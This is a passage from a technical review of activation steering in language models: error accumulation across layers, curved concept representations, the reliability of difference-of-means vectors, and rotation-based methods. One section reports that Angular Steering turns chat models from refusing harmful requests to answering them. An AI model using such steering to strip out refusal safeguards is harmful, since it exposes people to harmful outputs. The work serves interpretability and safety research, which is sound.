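The term $\varepsilon_i$ appears because the plan consists of average activations, and no single text's activations have to follow those averages from layer to layer. The matrix $\Phi_{k,i+1}$ describes how the layers in between and the controller together amplify or shrink an error before it reaches layer $k$.

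Suppose a model has 26 layers, like Gemma 2 2B, and each layer introduces an error equal to 2% of the original push, with all the errors pointing the same way. If later layers pass these errors on unchanged, they add up to 52% of the push. If each layer amplifies earlier errors by 5%, the total is 102%, about as large as the push itself. If a controller shrinks earlier errors by 10% at each layer, the total is 19%, but ordinary steering adds a vector without this correction.

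The same accumulation shortens the linear range. Imagine that each layer turns one number into another, with a slope of 1 and a second derivative of $c$. By the chain rule, the second derivative of two layers in a row is $2c$, and that of $n$ layers is $nc$. The range for the whole stack is then

$$\frac{2t}{nc},$$

which is the range of a single layer divided by $n$. If one layer is close to linear for pushes of up to 50 units, a stack of 20 is close to linear only up to 2.5. Bends in opposite directions would partly cancel, so real networks may do better than this. But the example shows how nearly linear layers are compatible with the derivative test, where most pushes failed after passing through all the remaining layers and the final conversion to a loss.

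## Why a direction found on some inputs fails on others

A small steering coefficient limits errors that grow with the size of the steering step, but it doesn't correct a vector that points in the wrong direction. This can happen when researchers compute the vector at one base point and add it at another.

### Monday's direction on a Thursday

The tangent to the weekday circle turns by 51.4 degrees from each day to the next. Thursday's tangent is therefore 154.3 degrees from Monday's, and the cosine between them is −0.90. The table shows the effect of adding 0.1 times Monday's tangent to each day's activation. A change of this size is well inside Monday's linear range.

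| Starting day | Cosine with Monday's tangent | Movement round the circle, in days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | +0.11 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | +0.06 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | −0.10 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.10 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | +0.08 |

Of the seven days of the week, the "next day" direction found at Monday moves three forwards and four backwards. A push ten times smaller would have about a tenth of the effect on each day, but the same four would still move backwards.

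We can't infer from the linear range which other inputs the vector will work on. If the tangent turns by at most $k$ radians per unit of distance along the curve, Monday's vector is guaranteed to point forwards only for activations within $\pi/(2k)$ of Monday, measured along the curve. On this circle, that is 1.75 days in either direction.

Averaging over all the days doesn't give a usable direction, because the seven tangents add up to zero. The differences between neighbouring days also add up to zero on any closed loop, since a full week of steps ends where it started. On an open curve, the average step is the displacement from the first value to the last, divided by the number of steps. For the helix used earlier, the average tangent over a full turn is (1, 0, 0), the same as the readout direction, so moving along it advances the concept from any starting point but leaves the curve.

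### When the context turns the direction

The direction can also change when the concept's value stays the same and the rest of the text changes. If $\varphi(v; c)$ is the encoding map and we treat the context $c$ as a single number, the tangent at a nearby input is approximately

$$\frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial v} + \frac{\partial^2 \varphi}{\partial v^2}\,\Delta v + \frac{\partial^2 \varphi}{\partial v\,\partial c}\,\Delta c.$$

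The $\Delta v$ term comes from the bend in the concept's curve, and the $\Delta c$ term comes from the context. In the earlier example of news reports and poems, only the context changed the direction.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found large differences between languages in Qwen3-32B's "assistant axis", which is the model's average activation when it answers as itself minus its average activation when it plays other characters. They computed the axis in 31 languages, using translations of the same prompts. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, with a mean of 0.743.

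Some of the difference between the English and Swahili axes must be noise, which can be estimated by repeating the extraction. Two English axes had a cosine of 0.969 with each other, and two Swahili axes had a cosine of 0.886. If the noise in each extraction is independent, it multiplies the true cosine between the languages by the square root of 0.969 × 0.886, or 0.93. Correcting for this gives a cosine of about 0.41 between the English and Swahili axes, an angle of 66 degrees, so noise explains very little of the gap.

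However, the axes may not all represent the same contrast. A judge model accepted 82% of responses as full role-play in languages common on the web, but only 38% in rare ones. The pattern held when Yoo and colleagues included all responses, but a model that plays characters less convincingly in Swahili would still produce a different axis for Swahili.

### Vectors that work on average and backfire on a third of inputs

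In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested differences of means as steering vectors on multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 14B Chat. The vectors often worked on average but had the opposite of the intended effect on many individual questions. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other. The effects shrank when the test prompts included instructions that the training prompts had lacked.

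*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, looks for the cause in the activations. It uses 36 of the same datasets, each covering one behaviour. One tests whether the model prefers immediate rewards, asking, for example, whether it would rather have 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Braun appended each of the two answers to the question in turn, recorded Llama 2 7B Chat's activation at layer 13, and subtracted one activation from the other. The steering vector was the average difference over 250 questions.

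He then added the vector with a coefficient of 1 on 500 other questions and measured how much the intended answer's score changed relative to the alternative's. Steering lowered this relative score on about a third of the questions overall, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets. Saturation can't explain these failures, because the difference between two scores has no upper limit.

The best predictors of steering success were how well the two classes separated along the steering direction and *directional agreement*, the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. Both rank correlations were statistically significant across the 36 datasets.

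Braun infers that steering is unreliable when a straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour, and that such behaviours may need nonlinear methods. He acknowledges that his evidence is correlational. An earlier workshop paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), concludes only that steering is unreliable when no "coherent direction" represents the behaviour. That conclusion is safer because a behaviour can lack a coherent direction for reasons other than curvature.

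### How much disagreement would a curve have to explain?

The thesis also reports how the length of a typical individual difference compares with the length of the steering vector. The ratio is about 2 for the most steerable datasets and more than 4 for the least steerable. We can convert this into an angle. If all the differences $\Delta_i$ have length $\ell$ and their average is $s$, their average cosine with $s$ is

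$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\Delta_i^\top s}{\ell\,\|s\|} = \frac{\|s\|^2}{\ell\,\|s\|} = \frac{\|s\|}{\ell}.$$

Lengths within a dataset don't vary much, so this is a reasonable approximation. A ratio of 2 means an average cosine of 0.5, and a ratio of 4 means 0.25. Even for the behaviours easiest to steer, a typical difference is about 60 degrees from the steering vector.

If curvature were the only cause, and the differences were equal steps along an arc of a circle, the ratio would equal the arc's length divided by its chord's. A ratio of 2 requires an arc of 217 degrees, and a ratio of 4 requires 284 degrees. A preference for money now over money later has no obvious quantity that would move the activation that far around a circle. Curves in more dimensions could behave differently, but bending along a single concept is unlikely to be the main source of disagreement here.

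A simpler explanation than curvature is that each difference mixes two concepts. The two answers in a pair differ in the behaviour they express and in their wording, such as "A" or "B". Suppose the behaviour contributes (1, 0) to every difference, while the letter contributes (0, 3.9) when B is the intended answer and (0, −3.9) when A is. Every difference then has a length of about 4. If A and B are the intended answer equally often, the average difference is (1, 0), which has a length of 1. The ratio of the two lengths is therefore about 4, even without curvature.

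Steering can fail in this flat example too. If B is the intended answer in 55% of the training pairs, the average is (1, 0.39), so the vector pushes every answer slightly towards B. When A is the intended answer, the vector makes it less likely if the scores depend much more on the letter than on the behaviour. Balancing the letters might not be enough in practice, because Tan and colleagues used balanced training data and still traced part of the unreliability to models' preferences for particular answer tokens.

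The vectors were not especially noisy. For most datasets, a vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all 500 pairs, which included those 150. If the differences had been pure noise, averaging 250 of them would have given a ratio of about 16. More data of the same kind would therefore have changed the vectors very little.

The least steerable datasets also had shorter steering vectors. Individual differences were about equally long in every dataset, so a ratio of 4 instead of 2 means a steering vector half as long. With the coefficient fixed at 1, steering changed the activations less in these datasets, which could by itself reduce the average effect. A smaller change would not normally reverse the effect, so the share of questions on which steering backfired is better evidence than the average.

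Linear classifiers separated the two classes almost completely, even in datasets that were hard to steer. This is little evidence that the behaviour was present in the activations, because the thesis measured separation on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the classifiers, and each activation has 4,096 entries. With more dimensions than points, a linear classifier can almost always separate two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random.

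Braun also built the vectors from seven types of prompt, with and without instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they performed about equally well on average. He interprets them as different straight approximations to one nonlinear representation. A flat representation could also produce this result, because two vectors 86 degrees apart can both be 43 degrees from a third direction that determines the answer. The vectors also often succeeded on different questions, and for some pairs of prompt types, their effects on individual questions were negatively correlated.

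### A concept that has no effect from that layer

Sometimes a steering vector fails on every input because researchers add it at the wrong layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) predicts such failures with linear accuracy, a measure of how often the logit lens, applied to the activations at one layer, ranks the correct answer first among all tokens. Computing it requires no training or steering.

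Billa tested the measure on 24 concept families, each with two possible answers, such as Europe/Asia or even/odd. He steered with a difference of means at each layer and recorded the largest rise in the target answer's probability. Across five models, the rank correlation between a family's highest linear accuracy and this rise was 0.86 to 0.91. Many families scored near zero on both, which inflates the correlation. Among families with a linear accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models.

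In Llama 3.1 8B, Billa found a linear accuracy of 0.70 for the continent family, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77. Parity had a linear accuracy below 0.05, and steering typically had an effect of less than 0.01. In Gemma 2 2B, parity had a linear accuracy of 0.27, yet steering still raised the probability by only 0.006. When Billa applied the logit lens to the steering vector, which is the difference between the class averages, more than 13,000 tokens ranked above "odd". The vector did not point to the right answer, even though the activations did fairly often.

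In another test on Gemma 2 2B, adding a London-to-Paris vector at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". At layer 13, the usual middle-layer choice, the vector had no effect on any of the completions shown. If the problem were a tangent direction that changes across the manifold, the vector would instead work on inputs near its base point and fail or backfire on others.

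In a second measurement, Billa trained a small nonlinear network to correct each activation before applying the logit lens, and the corrected activations often gave the right answer many layers earlier. He infers that the model already holds the concept at those layers in a nonlinear form. But a concept stored along a straight direction would also need correcting if that direction didn't match the token's output vector. For geography at layer 22, the tuned lens, which makes only a linear correction, raised accuracy from 0.26 to 0.70. Much of the gap at that layer was therefore linear, although the tuned lens did not fully remove the delay.

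### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang et al., 2026) explains, without assuming curved concepts, why a steering vector works on one input and fails on another. It assumes that every concept has one fixed direction, but that superposition makes these directions overlap, so changing one concept disturbs others.

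An input's *central axis* is the difference between an activation that expresses the target concept and the input's original activation. The axis is a sum of contributions from several concepts, so their components at right angles to it must cancel. For example, an axis of (5, 0) could be the sum of (3, 2) from the target concept and (2, −2) from another concept. The steering vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1) are both 11 degrees from this axis, but (5, 1) leans towards the target concept and (5, −1) leans towards the other.

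With more dimensions, a steering vector can lean away from the axis at any angle around it. The axis and the plane perpendicular to it define the hypothesis's cylinder. The angles that help the target concept form a *sensitive sector*. Each input has its own axis and sector, so the same steering vector can fall inside the sector for one input and outside it for another.

Gao and colleagues claim that nobody can predict the sector from the axis and the steering vector, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis. Their proof has a gap, because it compares a case where the target's sideways component is larger than the combined sideways components of the other concepts with a case where it is smaller. Neither case can occur, since the two must cancel, as 2 and −2 do in the example, and so are always the same size. The claim therefore depends on the experiments.

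The main experiments used 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. When the researchers shrank the part of a steering vector perpendicular to the axis, the concept appeared only at larger coefficients, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. They also mapped the effect of steering at different angles and found that the favourable angles stayed roughly the same along the axis. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, a set of conference slides (Gao, 2026), gives an example in which the prompt asks for help with a crossword and the target concept is C++ syntax. Depending on the angle, the answer turns into a programming lesson early or late.

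The cylindrical hypothesis and the curved-manifold explanation differ most clearly in their predictions for two inputs with nearly the same difference vector. If curvature explains the failures, such inputs have similar local directions, so the same steering vector should usually help both or harm both. Under the cylindrical hypothesis, they can respond quite differently. For pairs of inputs for the same concept, Gao and colleagues found no meaningful correlation (−0.034, in Gemma 2B at layer 9) between the similarity of the difference vectors and the gap between the steering coefficients at which the concept appeared.

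A correlation near zero is a problem for a simple curved account, but a noisy measurement could also produce one. The coefficient needed for an input depends partly on how likely the model was to express the concept before steering, and the comparison doesn't control for this. The result also doesn't contradict Braun's finding that agreement predicts which behaviours are easier to steer, because this test compares inputs within one concept.

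### A comparison that would separate the explanations

A failed steering vector is weak evidence of curvature, since each of these explanations also predicts failure. A better experiment would start with a separate direction for each input. To estimate it, researchers could write several paraphrases of the input, change only the target concept in each, and compute the resulting difference in activations twice, once from each half of the paraphrases. They would then steer the input separately with three vectors of equal length: its own difference, an average from inputs with similar values of the concept, and an average from the same number of randomly chosen inputs.

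| Explanation | Two estimates for one input | Steering with the input's own difference | Average from similar inputs against random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy vectors | Disagree | Unreliable | No better, but more examples help both |
| Concept has no effect from that layer | Can agree or disagree | Fails | Both fail |
| Several concepts mixed in the pairs | Agree | Works, but changes other things | No better once the other concepts are balanced |
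| Curved concept | Agree | Works for small pushes | Better, and more so the closer the values |
| Overlapping fixed directions (cylinder) | Agree | Works | Little or no better |

The context has to stay the same throughout, or a direction that changes with the language or topic could look like a curved concept. The averages being compared also need the same number of examples, because an average over a few neighbours is noisier than one over the whole dataset.

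Weekdays would be a good first case because the circle predicts the result for each day. Researchers could compute a "next day" vector from prompts about Monday, add a small multiple of it to prompts about every other day, and check which way each day moves. The circle predicts that Thursday and Friday, which lie on the opposite side from Monday, would move backwards. Noise would instead weaken the effect by a similar amount on all days, and a single fixed direction would move them all the same way. If Thursday and Friday moved forwards as readily as Monday, the circle could not determine the effect of steering.

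## Steering by rotation instead of addition

Even a direction that suits the input can do damage if researchers apply it badly. *Rotation steering* turns an activation towards a direction without changing the activation's length, instead of adding a vector to it.

### The argument for rotation

The argument for rotation is that normalization rescales the activation before each layer uses it, keeping the direction and discarding the length, so the content must be in the angle. Addition changes both length and angle, and how far it turns an activation depends on that activation's length and starting angle. An intervention should therefore set the angle and leave the length unchanged. Vu and Nguyen add a practical reason, which is that activations get longer with depth, so the coefficient for addition needs tuning at each layer, whereas an angle has the same range at every layer.

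Taken strictly, however, the premise about normalization undermines the case for rotation. If the next layer discards length, the extra length from addition doesn't affect it, so restoring the original length makes no difference to that layer. The case for rotation then depends on whether an angle is easier to control than a coefficient, and on whether length matters later in the network.

### The forerunner: Householder pseudo-rotation

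Pham and Nguyen (2024) argued in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* that additive steering with a large coefficient changes the activations' lengths and can reduce the text to gibberish, while a small coefficient barely changes behaviour.

Their method trains a linear probe without a constant, so that the boundary between desired and undesired activations passes through the origin. It leaves activations on the desired side alone. An activation $a$ on the undesired side is first reflected across the boundary, using the probe's weights $w$:

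$$\dot a = a - \frac{2\,w^\top a}{w^\top w}\,w.$$

A small network then predicts the angle $\gamma_1$ by which $a$ should turn. With $\gamma_2$ as the angle between $a$ and its reflection, the result is

$$\hat a = \frac{a\,\sin(\gamma_2-\gamma_1) + \dot a\,\sin\gamma_1}{\sin\gamma_2}.$$

For example, let $a$ be (−3, 4) and $w$ be (1, 0). The reflection is (3, 4), which is 73.7 degrees from $a$. If the network predicts a turn of 90 degrees, the formula gives about 1.04 × (3, 4) − 0.29 × (−3, 4). With unrounded coefficients, this is (4, 3), which still has length 5. Since the reflection differs from $a$ only along $w$, the method always rotates within the plane spanned by the activation $a$ and the readout direction $w$.

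On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the method raised Llama 2 7B Chat's multiple-choice accuracy from 30% to 52%. Adding a fixed steering vector raised it to 34%, as did adding a vector that a network predicted separately for each activation. The second comparison favours rotation, although that network had a harder task because it had to predict thousands of numbers instead of one angle. Reflection without the learned angle left accuracy at 30%. In Mistral 7B, the full method raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

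### Angular Steering: turning within a fixed plane

Vu and Nguyen's *Angular Steering* uses one plane for all activations. They compute a difference of means between harmful and harmless requests after each normalization step, and take the one most similar to the others as the feature direction $b_1$. The second axis, $b_2$, is the first principal component of all these differences, minus its part along $b_1$. If $p$ is the part of an activation $h$ that lies in this plane, steering to the angle $\theta$ gives

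$$h' = h - p + \|p\|\,(\cos\theta\, b_1 + \sin\theta\, b_2).$$

Suppose the first two coordinates form the plane. Steering (−3, 4, 12) to an angle of 36.9 degrees gives (4, 3, 12), and steering it to 0 degrees gives (5, 0, 12). The third entry never changes, so the rotation preserves whatever lies outside the plane. This also limits how closely the activation can align with $b_1$. The activation has length 13 and its component in the plane has length 5, so its cosine with $b_1$ can't exceed 5/13, or about 0.38.

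Rotating activations through a full circle took chat models from refusing harmful requests to answering them and back again, with evasive replies in between. The effect was weakest in Gemma 2 9B. Rotating in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models. Scores on general benchmarks mostly stayed steady, except in Qwen 2.5 3B, where they dropped at about a third of the angles. These results come from an adaptive variant that rotates only activations with a positive projection on $b_1$. Without that restriction, the two 3B models often produced incoherent text.

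Vu and Nguyen also claim that addition and direction removal are special cases of rotation. They split $h$ into a part along a unit feature direction $d$ and a perpendicular part $h_\perp$. Adding $\alpha d$ leaves $h_\perp$ unchanged, so after rescaling to its original length, the activation has rotated within the plane of $h$ and $d$. Removing the direction leaves only $h_\perp$, which is at 90 degrees to $d$. The derivation is correct, but the plane of $h$ and $d$ changes with every activation, whereas Angular Steering uses a fixed plane. For example, removing the first coordinate from (−3, 4, 12) and rescaling gives (0, 4.11, 12.33), but rotating to 90 degrees in the fixed plane of the first two coordinates gives (0, 5, 12).

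They compared the two kinds of plane using perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. They computed the perplexity of the steered text under the unsteered model at every 10 degrees of rotation. Each table cell gives the mean over the circle, with the highest value in brackets.

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed plane | Plane of activation and feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.6 | 2.9 (4.0) | 5.6 (56.7) |
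| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.6 | 2.1 (2.7) | 4.8 (33.5) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.2 | 3.2 (6.0) | 3.6 (13.0) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.0 | 8.8 (17.2) | 3.7 (33.7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 9.4 (15.7) | 15.3 (62.2) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 | 2.2 (2.3) | 8.3 (35.1) |

The fixed plane had the lower peak perplexity in every model and the lower mean perplexity in all but Llama 3.2 3B. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good text, though, because repetitive text is also easy to predict.

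Vu and Nguyen attribute the difference to interference, since the plane of activation and feature can contain unrelated features. But the table also compares interventions of very different sizes, because steering to the same angle changes the activation much more in that plane than in the fixed plane. Steering (−3, 4, 12) to 0 degrees gives (13, 0, 0) in the plane of activation and feature, which keeps nothing of the original text, and (5, 0, 12) in the fixed plane. Benchmark scores in the plane of activation and feature were close to normal only near 90 degrees, where the rotation just removes the feature.

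Vu and Nguyen tuned rotation and addition separately within the plane spanned by the activation and the feature direction. They found that the two methods controlled refusal almost equally well in all six models, as their derivation predicts.

### Spherical Steering: a great circle to a target score

*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) rotates activations along a great circle towards a target direction. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), that direction is the difference of means, and its opposite represents the undesired behaviour. A gate allows the rotation only if the activation is sufficiently closer to the undesired direction than to the target.

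Aparin and Gaintseva study a version without the gate. Let $s$ be the concept direction, scaled to length 1, and $r$ the activation's length. Its *concept score* $c$ is its cosine with $s$, and $v$ is the unit vector along the rest of the activation. To reach a target score $\gamma$, the method sets

$$y = r\left(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v\right).$$

For (−3, 4) and the direction (1, 0), $r$ is 5, $c$ is −0.6 and $v$ is (0, 1). A target of 0.8 gives 5 × (0.8, 0.6), or (4, 3), the same result as the pseudo-rotation above. For (−3, 4, 12), the same target gives (10.4, 2.5, 7.4). Spherical Steering can reach any target score, but it shrinks the rest of the activation to keep the total length fixed. Angular Steering leaves everything outside its plane unchanged and can't reach a score of 0.8 for (−3, 4, 12).

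The original method uses a gate, which makes it hard to attribute its results to rotation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used the gated version and notes that one of its comparisons does not separate the effect of the gate from that of the geometry. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) compared a spherical update with a matched additive one and found that the spherical update defended better against harmful prompts. If "matched" means tangent steps of equal length, the additive update also rotated the activations by a smaller angle, because the angle produced by addition levels off as the step grows.

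### The Conditional Optimal Bridge: a path that depends on the data

The methods so far fix either the plane or the target direction in advance. The Conditional Optimal Bridge of Dalili and colleagues instead computes a direction at each activation from stored examples of desired and undesired behaviour. It links the two sets with a *Schrödinger bridge*, the random motion that carries the undesired distribution to the desired one while differing least from plain diffusion on the sphere.

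In practice, the bridge supplies weights for the examples. At an activation $x$, scaled to length 1, the steering field $v(x)$ is a weighted average of the tangent vectors towards desired examples, minus a weighted average of those towards undesired ones. The method then takes a step of angle $\Delta$:

$$x_{k+1} = \cos\Delta\; x_k + \sin\Delta\;\frac{v(x_k)}{\|v(x_k)\|}.$$

Each step follows a great circle, but the method recomputes $v$ after every step, so the whole path can bend. The size of a step is

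$$\Delta = \frac{T}{K}\,s\,g\,\theta_0,$$

where $T$ is the overall strength, $K$ the number of steps and $\theta_0$ the starting angle to the difference of means. The factor $s$ shrinks the step for activations that already lean towards the desired behaviour, using a score adapted from Spherical Steering. The gate $g$ shrinks it for prompts that are unlike the stored examples. An activation at right angles to the difference of means has an $s$ of 0.5. With a $T$ of 0.65 and the gate fully open, it turns by 29 degrees in ten steps of 2.9.

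Bending the path improved steering only a little. In tests by Dalili and colleagues, a single straight step raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative from 43.0% to 64.6%, and ten steps raised it to 68.5%. Using ten steps instead of one added 0.4 points in Mistral 7B and 1.5 in Falcon 7B. The bridge's weights mattered even less. With the gate on, giving all examples equal weight lowered the score from 63.6% to 62.9%.

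The gate did far more than rotation to protect the model's other abilities. With the gate, Llama solved 49.5% of a set of school maths problems, about as many as without steering. Without the gate, it solved 0.6%, even though rotation preserved the length of every steered activation.

In the same paper's comparison with ordinary addition, gated Spherical Steering gave more truthful but less informative answers, and it beat addition on the combined measure in only one of four models. It also did not reliably protect fluency. When the methods steered models away from toxic text, perplexity in Falcon 7B was 76 with addition and 22 with rotation, but in Qwen 2.5 7B it was 28 with addition and 68 with rotation.

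### Separating angle from length

Aparin and Gaintseva vary length while holding the angle fixed, which none of the earlier comparisons does. They steer truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, at a single layer three-quarters of the way through each network.

Linear probes on normalized activations came within one percentage point of probes on the original activations, in every model and dataset. Probes given only the length scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing, even in Gemma 2 9B, where lengths vary widely. For these concepts, at least, the information that a linear probe can read is in the activation's direction.

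Addition can reach the same angle as Spherical Steering if each token gets its own coefficient:

$$\alpha = r\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - c\right).$$

For (−3, 4) and a target of 0.8, the coefficient is 8.33 and the result is (5.33, 4), which has length 6.67. Rescaling to length 5 gives (4, 3) again. Matched addition followed by renormalization always gives exactly the same result as Spherical Steering, because adding a multiple of $s$ doesn't change the direction of the part perpendicular to $s$.

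Without the renormalization, addition multiplies the length by $\sqrt{1-c^2}/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$. An activation that starts at right angles to $s$ becomes 5% longer at a target of 0.3, 15% longer at 0.5 and 40% longer at 0.7. Spherical Steering, which keeps the original length, did worse than matched addition at high targets, with much higher perplexity and a greater loss of general knowledge. This suggests that keeping the original length is not always best, because the benefit should have been clearest at those targets.

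To confirm that length was responsible, Aparin and Gaintseva multiplied the result of Spherical Steering by a factor $\beta$, which changes its length but not its angle. The table shows the gain on the steered behaviour in percentage points and perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's.

| Target score | Gain, $\beta=1$ | Gain, $\beta=1.2$ | Perplexity, $\beta=1$ | Perplexity, $\beta=1.2$ |
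|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

They conclude that steering needs two separate parameters, an angle that controls the concept and a length that controls stability. The table supports separating them, but the extra length helps most where steering has already failed. At a target of 0.7, perplexity is 83.5 times its normal value even with the extra length, and the gain is smaller than at 0.3. At 0.3, most of the gain is available with only a modest rise in perplexity, and length hardly matters.

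The next layer discards the activation's length, so the next block's input is identical for every $\beta$, and any benefit from a longer activation must arise later. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for other information. A simpler explanation is that later blocks turn a longer residual stream less. With a $\beta$ of 1.2, an output at right angles to the stream that would have turned it by 27 degrees turns it by only 23. If later blocks respond badly to a strongly steered input, the longer stream limits the damage.

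### One coefficient, one angle or one target

Aparin and Gaintseva also compared three methods that apply the same strength to every token: ordinary addition, addition followed by renormalization, and rotation by a fixed angle. They set each method's strength so that the average concept score matched the target. Individual scores still varied widely, while the per-token methods hit the target every time.

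Ordinary addition behaved almost the same with and without renormalization. Rotation by a fixed angle also preserves length, yet its perplexity was much higher at high targets. This may be partly because rotation turns every activation by the same angle, while addition turns those with lower concept scores further. Take two activations of equal length with concept scores of −0.2 and 0.2. Adding a concept vector of the same length brings the scores to 0.63 and 0.77. Rotating both activations by 46 degrees gives nearly the same average, but scores of 0.57 and 0.84. The second activation therefore keeps less of its original content under rotation than under addition.

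These results don't explain why renormalizing does almost no harm when all tokens share one coefficient but a great deal when each token has its own. The cause could be the first token of the prompt, whose activation in Llama and Qwen models can be far longer than the rest. If ordinary activations have length 100 and the first has length 1,000, adding a perpendicular vector of length 100 to each turns the ordinary ones by 45 degrees and the first by only about 6. Methods that set an angle or a target score turn the first token's activation as far as the others, which could disrupt other tokens' attention to it. Leaving the first token unsteered would test this explanation.

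### Where the premises fall short

The evidence that angle carries content covers a few broad concepts, each with two classes. Length carries other information. For instance, it distinguishes the first token from the rest, and it determines how much later blocks can change an activation. A method that preserves length keeps this information, which is a different justification from claiming that length doesn't matter.

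Angular Steering rotates activations after normalization, when the learned gain has already stretched the sphere into an ellipsoid, so the rotation can move an activation off the ellipsoid. With a gain of (2, 1), the normalized activation (1.41, 0) becomes (2.83, 0). A quarter turn takes it to (0, 2.83), which is twice as long as any normalized activation in that direction. Rotating before the gain avoids this, but the gain then changes the angle the researcher set. For example, a direction 45 degrees from the first axis ends up 27 degrees from it.

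The most serious limitation of rotation for a curved concept is that it follows a great circle, which may not match the concept's own curve. Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether this is the right path by moving steered activations off it while holding their length and concept score fixed. A deviation of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, in the remaining part of the activation raised perplexity by 22 to 23% on average. They take this as evidence that the great circle is the relevant path. But none of the deviations they tested followed the concept's own curve. They went in random directions, along principal components or towards concepts from other datasets, and mixing in unrelated content would do harm on any path.

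On the weekday circle of radius 10 around a shared vector of length 100, Monday and Thursday are only 11 degrees apart as seen from the origin. Rotating Monday's activation halfway to Thursday's, by less than 6 degrees, leaves it 2.2 units from the circle's centre, as does rescaling the midpoint of the chord between them. The rotation preserves the activation's length but still loses most of the information about the day. To avoid this, the path must be fitted to the weekday activations.

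## Steering along a fitted curve

A path fitted to the weekday activations would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday on its way from Monday to Thursday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) built such paths for Llama 3.1 8B and compared them with straight ones. They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs to check whether a path that follows the activations also gives sensible outputs along the way.

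### One curve for activations and one for outputs

The answers in the four main tasks are weekdays, months, letters and ages, all of which have an order. In a typical prompt, the model has to name the day four days after Monday. Wurgaft and colleagues recorded the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32 and grouped the prompts by correct answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" are both in the Wednesday group.

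They kept 64 principal components and averaged the activations for each answer. They then drew a *cubic spline*, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, exactly through these averages. The weekday and month curves are closed loops, while the letter and age curves have two ends. Each point on a curve has a coordinate, so one can specify a position halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

An output here is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for everything else. The squares of the square roots of these probabilities add up to 1, so taking square roots puts every output on a sphere of radius 1. The *Hellinger distance* between two outputs $p$ and $q$ is then

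$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,\big\|\sqrt p - \sqrt q\big\|,$$

which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with no overlap. The weekday outputs also form a loop, because when the model favours Friday, most of the remaining probability goes to Thursday and Saturday.

Wurgaft and colleagues ran three tests on each task, and each compares the activation curve with a straight line:

| Task | Match with output distances: curve / line | Departure from natural outputs: curve / line | Fit to the activation curve (R²): optimized path / line |
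|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

The first test correlates distances between activations with distances along the output curve. The correlations of 0.999 are less impressive than they look, because two curves through the ages would agree closely almost whatever their shapes. Suppose we joined 91 unrelated points in a fixed order by steps of similar length. The distance along the chain from the 20th point to the 50th would be about 30 steps, whatever shape the chain had.

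The straight-line figures are more informative. On a perfect circle, straight-line distances would correlate at about 0.98 with distances around the circle. The values of 0.89 and 0.53 are lower because the fitted loops wind through more dimensions than a circle does. Some of this winding could be noise, since the weekday task has only 49 prompts, seven for each average.

### Moving along the curve and across it

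Interventions give stronger evidence. For each pair of answers, Wurgaft and colleagues moved from one answer's average activation to the other's in 50 steps, along either the fitted curve or a straight line, and inserted each step's activation into 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday, while along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated tokens exceeded that of any single answer.

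The second test measures how far these outputs are from the output curve. At each step, with $p$ as the model's output and $q$ as the nearest point on the output curve, the departure is

$$-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\,q_i},$$

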